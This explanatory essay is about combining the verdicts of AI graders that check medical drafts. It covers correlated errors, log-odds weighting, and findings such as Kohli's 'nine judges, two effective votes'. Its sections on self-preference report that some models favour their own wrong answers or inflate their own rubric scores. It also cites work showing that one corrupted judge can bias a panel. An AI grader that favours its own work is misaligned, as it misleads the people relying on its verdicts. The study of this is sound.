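With only two graders, A and B, the agreement rate can't show whether they are peers. If they agree on 74% of drafts, A could be 90% accurate and B 80%, or the reverse, or both could be about 85% accurate. Even with three graders, estimating accuracy from agreement requires assuming that they do better than chance, because three graders who were wrong as often as these are right would agree equally often.

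The assumption of independent errors is the hardest to defend. Suppose A, B and C are all 80% accurate, but A and C make many of the same mistakes and so agree on 88% of drafts. B's errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them on 68%. The calculation would then estimate accuracy at about 94% for A and C and about 71% for B, rating B lower only because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

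AI graders are likely to violate the assumption that graders' errors are independent. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) expect some correlation to remain between language models' errors because the models learn from similar data. Errors also become correlated when drafts vary in difficulty, since graders tend to make their mistakes on the hard ones.

### What a judge can rank without gold labels

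Vossler and colleagues study the related problem of whether AI judges can put other models in the right order when nobody knows the correct scores. They prove that this depends on how many scores the judge can give.

With two possible scores, such as pass and fail, even one inaccurate judge can be enough to rank models correctly. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model that gives good answers half the time will get a pass rate of 55%, and one that gives good answers 60% of the time will get 60%. Any judge that passes good answers more often than bad ones will put the better model ahead. This works without knowing the judge's error rates, as long as they are the same for every model it grades. If a judge treats its own answers differently, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models.

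With three or more scores, this is no longer guaranteed. Vossler and colleagues prove it geometrically, but an example with invented numbers shows the problem. A judge gives each of 100 answers from model X and 100 from model Y a score of 1, 2 or 3:

| | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 | Average if the judge is always right | Average if it marks a third of true 2s as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30, 40, 30 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
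| Model Y | 34, 30, 36 | 2.02 | 2.17 |

Y is slightly better if the judge makes no mistakes, but X is better if the judge gives a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2. The judge's scores fit both possibilities, and scoring more answers wouldn't show which is true. Adding judges isn't guaranteed to show it either.

This doesn't mean such rankings are usually wrong. Vossler and colleagues checked how rankings on five benchmarks changed when they allowed judges to treat some models differently from others. The rankings hardly changed on three of the benchmarks, including two that use more than two scores. They changed more on the other two, one of which was MMLU-Pro. Answers on MMLU-Pro are either right or wrong, so having only two scores doesn't help much if the judge is harder on some models than on others.

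The result is about ranking the models that a judge grades, not the judges themselves. If the service had two models writing drafts, A's pass rates could show which one writes better, and so could B's, even if B were a much less accurate grader, provided B passed good drafts more often than bad ones. To find out whether A and B are peers, she would still need gold labels for some of the drafts they disagree on.

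## How should the verdicts of peers be combined when they share errors?

Suppose the clinicians' labels show that A and B are peers, so that neither verdict deserves more weight when they disagree. The person who runs the service still has to decide how reassured to be when they agree, and that depends on how many of their mistakes they share. Imagine again that each grader misjudges 100 of 1,000 drafts:

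| Mistakes they share | Drafts they agree on | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0% |
| 10 (as expected if errors are independent) | 820 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

A and B are equally accurate in every row, so they are always peers. But in the bottom row, B's verdict never adds anything to A's. She therefore can't learn what an agreed verdict is worth by testing whether A and B are peers. She needs the clinicians' labels on the drafts where A and B agree.

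### Weighing independent verdicts

If the graders' errors are independent, there is a simple rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose a grader has accuracy *p* on fit and unfit drafts alike. It marks a fit draft fit with probability *p*, and an unfit draft fit with probability 1 − *p*. Its "fit" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the draft is fit by *p*/(1 − *p*). With several graders, one multiplies these factors together. Adding their logarithms gives the same result, so each grader gets a weight of

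ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

with a plus sign if it marks the draft fit and a minus sign if it marks the draft unfit. If fit and unfit drafts are equally common, a positive total means that the draft is probably fit. Otherwise, one also adds the logarithm of the odds that a random draft is fit.

A grader that guesses has a weight of 0, a 70% accurate grader has a weight of 0.85, and a 90% accurate grader has a weight of 2.20. Three independent 70% graders have a combined weight of 2.54, so they outweigh one 90% grader. If all three mark a draft fit and the 90% grader marks it unfit, the chance that it is fit is about 59%. But if the three always err together, they count as one grader with a weight of 0.85, and the chance that the draft is fit falls to about 21%.

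Much less overlap would reverse the result. Suppose the three graders share a single verdict on some drafts, which is right 70% of the time, and judge the rest independently. If they share a verdict in this way on more than about 5% of drafts, the 90% grader's verdict should outweigh theirs. Three independent 70% graders are all wrong only 2.7% of the time, so even a few shared mistakes greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement.

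The rule also needs adjusting for lenient graders. In the earlier example with 2,000 drafts, B passed 99% of good drafts and 19% of bad ones. B's pass therefore has a weight of ln(0.99/0.19), or 1.65, and its fail a weight of ln(0.81/0.01), or 4.39. Both of A's verdicts have a weight of 2.20. If A passes a draft and B fails it, the total is about −2.2, which makes the draft 90% likely to be bad, the same result we got by counting the disagreements.

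### Nine judges, about two votes

AI graders rarely make independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven companies overlap. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

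For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The formula comes from survey research, where nine people from one household provide less information than nine strangers. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6.

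Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if the same judges had erred independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. The table compares this simulated accuracy with that of the real panel and its most accurate member. The last row reports a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
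|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every task, though one needs gold labels to know which judge is best. Some of the overlap on the first three tasks may come from judges interpreting the labels in the same way, rather than from mistakes. When all nine judges missed an MNLI item, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", which suggests that models apply that label more readily than people do. Shared interpretation can't explain all of the overlap, because the number of effective votes was lowest on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a majority of annotators.

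Choosing judges from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for two judges from the same company to 0.39. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Newer models have since replaced most of the panel, and Kohli notes that future models may be less correlated.

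Kohli concludes that no method of weighting can make up for correlated judges. The panel's accuracy on MNLI was 72.0%. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised it only to 72.2%, and Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's accuracy from the verdicts alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four tasks, the two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. But using only the best judge's verdicts is also a method of weighting, and on SNLI it would have closed nearly half of the gap.

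Some newer methods take the correlations into account. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that treating correlated judges as independent can make the combined verdict confidently wrong, and shows that adjusting each judge's weight can correct for this in some cases. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *From Many Voices to One*, estimate the correlations together with other influences on the scores, such as answer length. According to Kohli, their method reduced errors by up to 25%. Kohli expects such methods to face the same limit but didn't test this one. The only correlation-based weighting Kohli tested closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench and did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

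### Graders that judge their own work

A grader can also share errors with the model that wrote the draft. If A runs on the same model that drafts the service's replies, that model may leave out a warning when drafting and then fail to flag the omission when grading.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, the largest Qwen model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

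A model that prefers its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to recognise the solution to a problem it can't solve. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, authorship made no difference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. The excess varied a lot between models. On factual questions, the largest Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, which was 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For a small Llama model, the difference was 0.3 points.

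It matters little to the service whether A passes a bad draft out of favouritism or because it can't see the fault, but the remedies differ. Having A grade another model's drafts would remove favouritism, but A would still miss faults it can't recognise in anyone's work. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had an inconsistent effect once they applied their baseline.

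A rubric doesn't remove the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that one small Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference bias. The bias was comparatively low on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify.

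One solution is to exclude the scores that graders give their own work, as Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) did when ranking models in *Agents-as-Peers* (a protocol also known as PeerRank). Twelve models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every model's answers from 1 to 10. Most models scored their own answers higher than the other eleven did.

To see which scores were more informative, Margalit and colleagues repeated the scoring on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers. The models' accuracy correlated at 0.904 with their peers' scores and at 0.538 with their self-scores. Favouritism may explain only part of this difference, because some judges are stricter than others, and each self-score comes from a different judge while a peer score averages eleven. Peer scores were less reliable for individual answers than for ranking whole models. On 540 answers to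 the models' own questions, peer scores correlated at 0.52 with one human annotator's ratings. A service deciding whether to send a particular draft needs graders that are reliable on individual answers.

Two graders should not be treated as peers if self-preference makes one less likely than the other to be right on a part of the class that can be identified in advance. Suppose A's underlying model wrote 300 of 1,000 drafts. On those drafts, A alone is right on 10 and B alone on 20. On the other 700, A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 20. Each grader is right in 40 of the 80 disagreements, so they are peers on the class as a whole. But the person who runs the service knows which model wrote each draft, so when the graders disagree about a draft by A's model, she should trust B twice as much as A.

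If the class contains no drafts by either grader's model, self-preference can't affect the comparison. If A and B both run on the model that wrote the drafts, they may well be peers, but both could miss the faults that model tends to produce.

### Averaging, weighting, deferring or referring

With two pass-or-fail graders, weighting amounts to deferring to the grader with the larger weight, unless fit drafts are so common or so rare that their frequency decides the matter instead. If A and B are peers whose passes and fails are equally reliable, their weights cancel out when they disagree, leaving only the frequency of fit drafts to go on, which is the correct result on the equal-weight view.

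Averaging is possible if the graders report how confident they are. Suppose graders A and B are both 80% confident that a draft is fit. The average is 80%, whereas adding log-odds weights gives 94%. The average is right if B only repeats what A noticed, and 94% is right if their errors are independent. For graders that share some errors, the answer usually lies in between, so averaging is the more cautious choice.

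*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that one corrupted judge can bias a panel's average without limit. Rubric scores have a maximum and a minimum, which limits the damage, but one faulty grader can still change a verdict. If four graders give a draft 4 out of 5 and a faulty fifth always gives 1, the average is 3.4, below a pass mark of 4. The median, or middle score, is still 4, so the draft would pass. But the median would also ignore a fifth grader that gave the draft 1 because it had noticed a dangerous dose.

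If one grader is clearly better, deferring to it is often the best policy, as the results for Kohli's best judges suggest. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses how far such deference should go when a person relies on an AI system that is more reliable than she is. One view is that the system's verdict should replace her own reasons, since mixing in less reliable judgements will make her wrong more often. Lange objects that even a superior system can miss something she knows, and that its opacity makes this hard to notice. He thinks she should treat its verdict as a weighty reason alongside her own. In practice, she would normally defer, but would reconsider in four situations:

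- The question is outside the area where someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

A disagreement between peers is the third of these situations, so Lange's rule doesn't justify her in continuing to defer to A when B, its peer, disagrees. The fourth situation could apply even if A were the better grader. If B points out that cold remedies contain paracetamol and A's explanation never mentions them, she has reason to think A missed something.

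A less accurate grader's verdict can also be useful even if it never decides a case. Suppose A is 90% accurate, B is 70% accurate, their errors are independent, and fit and unfit drafts are equally common. A's verdict should prevail whenever the two disagree, but it is about 95% likely to be right when B agrees and only 79% likely when B disagrees, so B's verdicts can be used to choose which of A's to check.

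Whether to refer a draft to a clinician depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a review. Assume that the clinician is always right. If two peers disagree and there is no other reason to prefer either verdict, either choice will be wrong half the time, so a review is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than two reviews. If A and B each make 100 mistakes and share 50 of them, as in the third row of the first table, 5.6% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. Reviewing those drafts is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than 18 reviews. The same reasoning applies to unconfirmed peers, because there is no better reason to side with either of them.

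In Kohli's MNLI results, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every split decision to a person would have covered about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but it would have meant reviewing 68% of the items. It would also have missed the 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. The service should therefore refer a random sample of agreed drafts as well as the disputed ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest directing human review towards the kinds of task that the grader itself tends to get wrong.

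### What averaging discards

Three graders that all give a draft 4 out of 5 have the same average as three that give it 5, 5 and 2. In the second case, one grader may have noticed something the other two missed, but the average doesn't show this.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that it is a mistake to discard the information in disagreement, even when a question has a correct answer. They are responding to a common assumption that disagreement matters only on subjective questions and is noise to average away on factual ones. They point out that medical experts disagree in informative ways when labelling clinical data.

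Part of their argument is that disagreement is higher-order evidence. If you learn that the people who labelled a dataset often disagreed about a certain kind of case, you should be less confident in a system trained on those labels. If the dataset contains only the majority's labels, you can't tell whether they disagreed. Similarly, in the service's records, the entry "fit" for the paracetamol draft looks the same whether A and B agreed or she overruled B.

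A minority may also know something that the majority doesn't. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. A majority vote would discard her verdict as an outlier. They therefore recommend asking for reasons as well as verdicts, because a verdict that rests on a fallacy deserves less weight and a conclusion that people reach through different reasoning deserves more. They don't claim that every minority opinion is worth keeping.

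Their argument is mainly about people, who notice different things because their experience and expertise differ. Kohli's results suggest that AI graders have less of this variety, even when they come from different companies. But the person who runs the service can check a stated reason, such as "many cold remedies also contain paracetamol", even if it isn't what led to the verdict, whereas an average score contains no reasons to check.

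Fazelpour and Fleisher also doubt the value of having people judge in isolation, because people who judge alone can't learn from each other's reasons. With AI graders, a researcher can save their first verdicts before letting them exchange reasons, and then compare what each grader found alone with what it accepted after the exchange.

It therefore makes sense to store each grader's verdict and reason, the model that wrote the draft, and the clinician's decision, even if the service acts on a single combined verdict. Suppose that after a few months the log contains 20 drafts that only B failed, all for a missing warning, and that clinicians agreed with B on 18. She could then add the warning to the rubric, or let B decide disputes of that kind.
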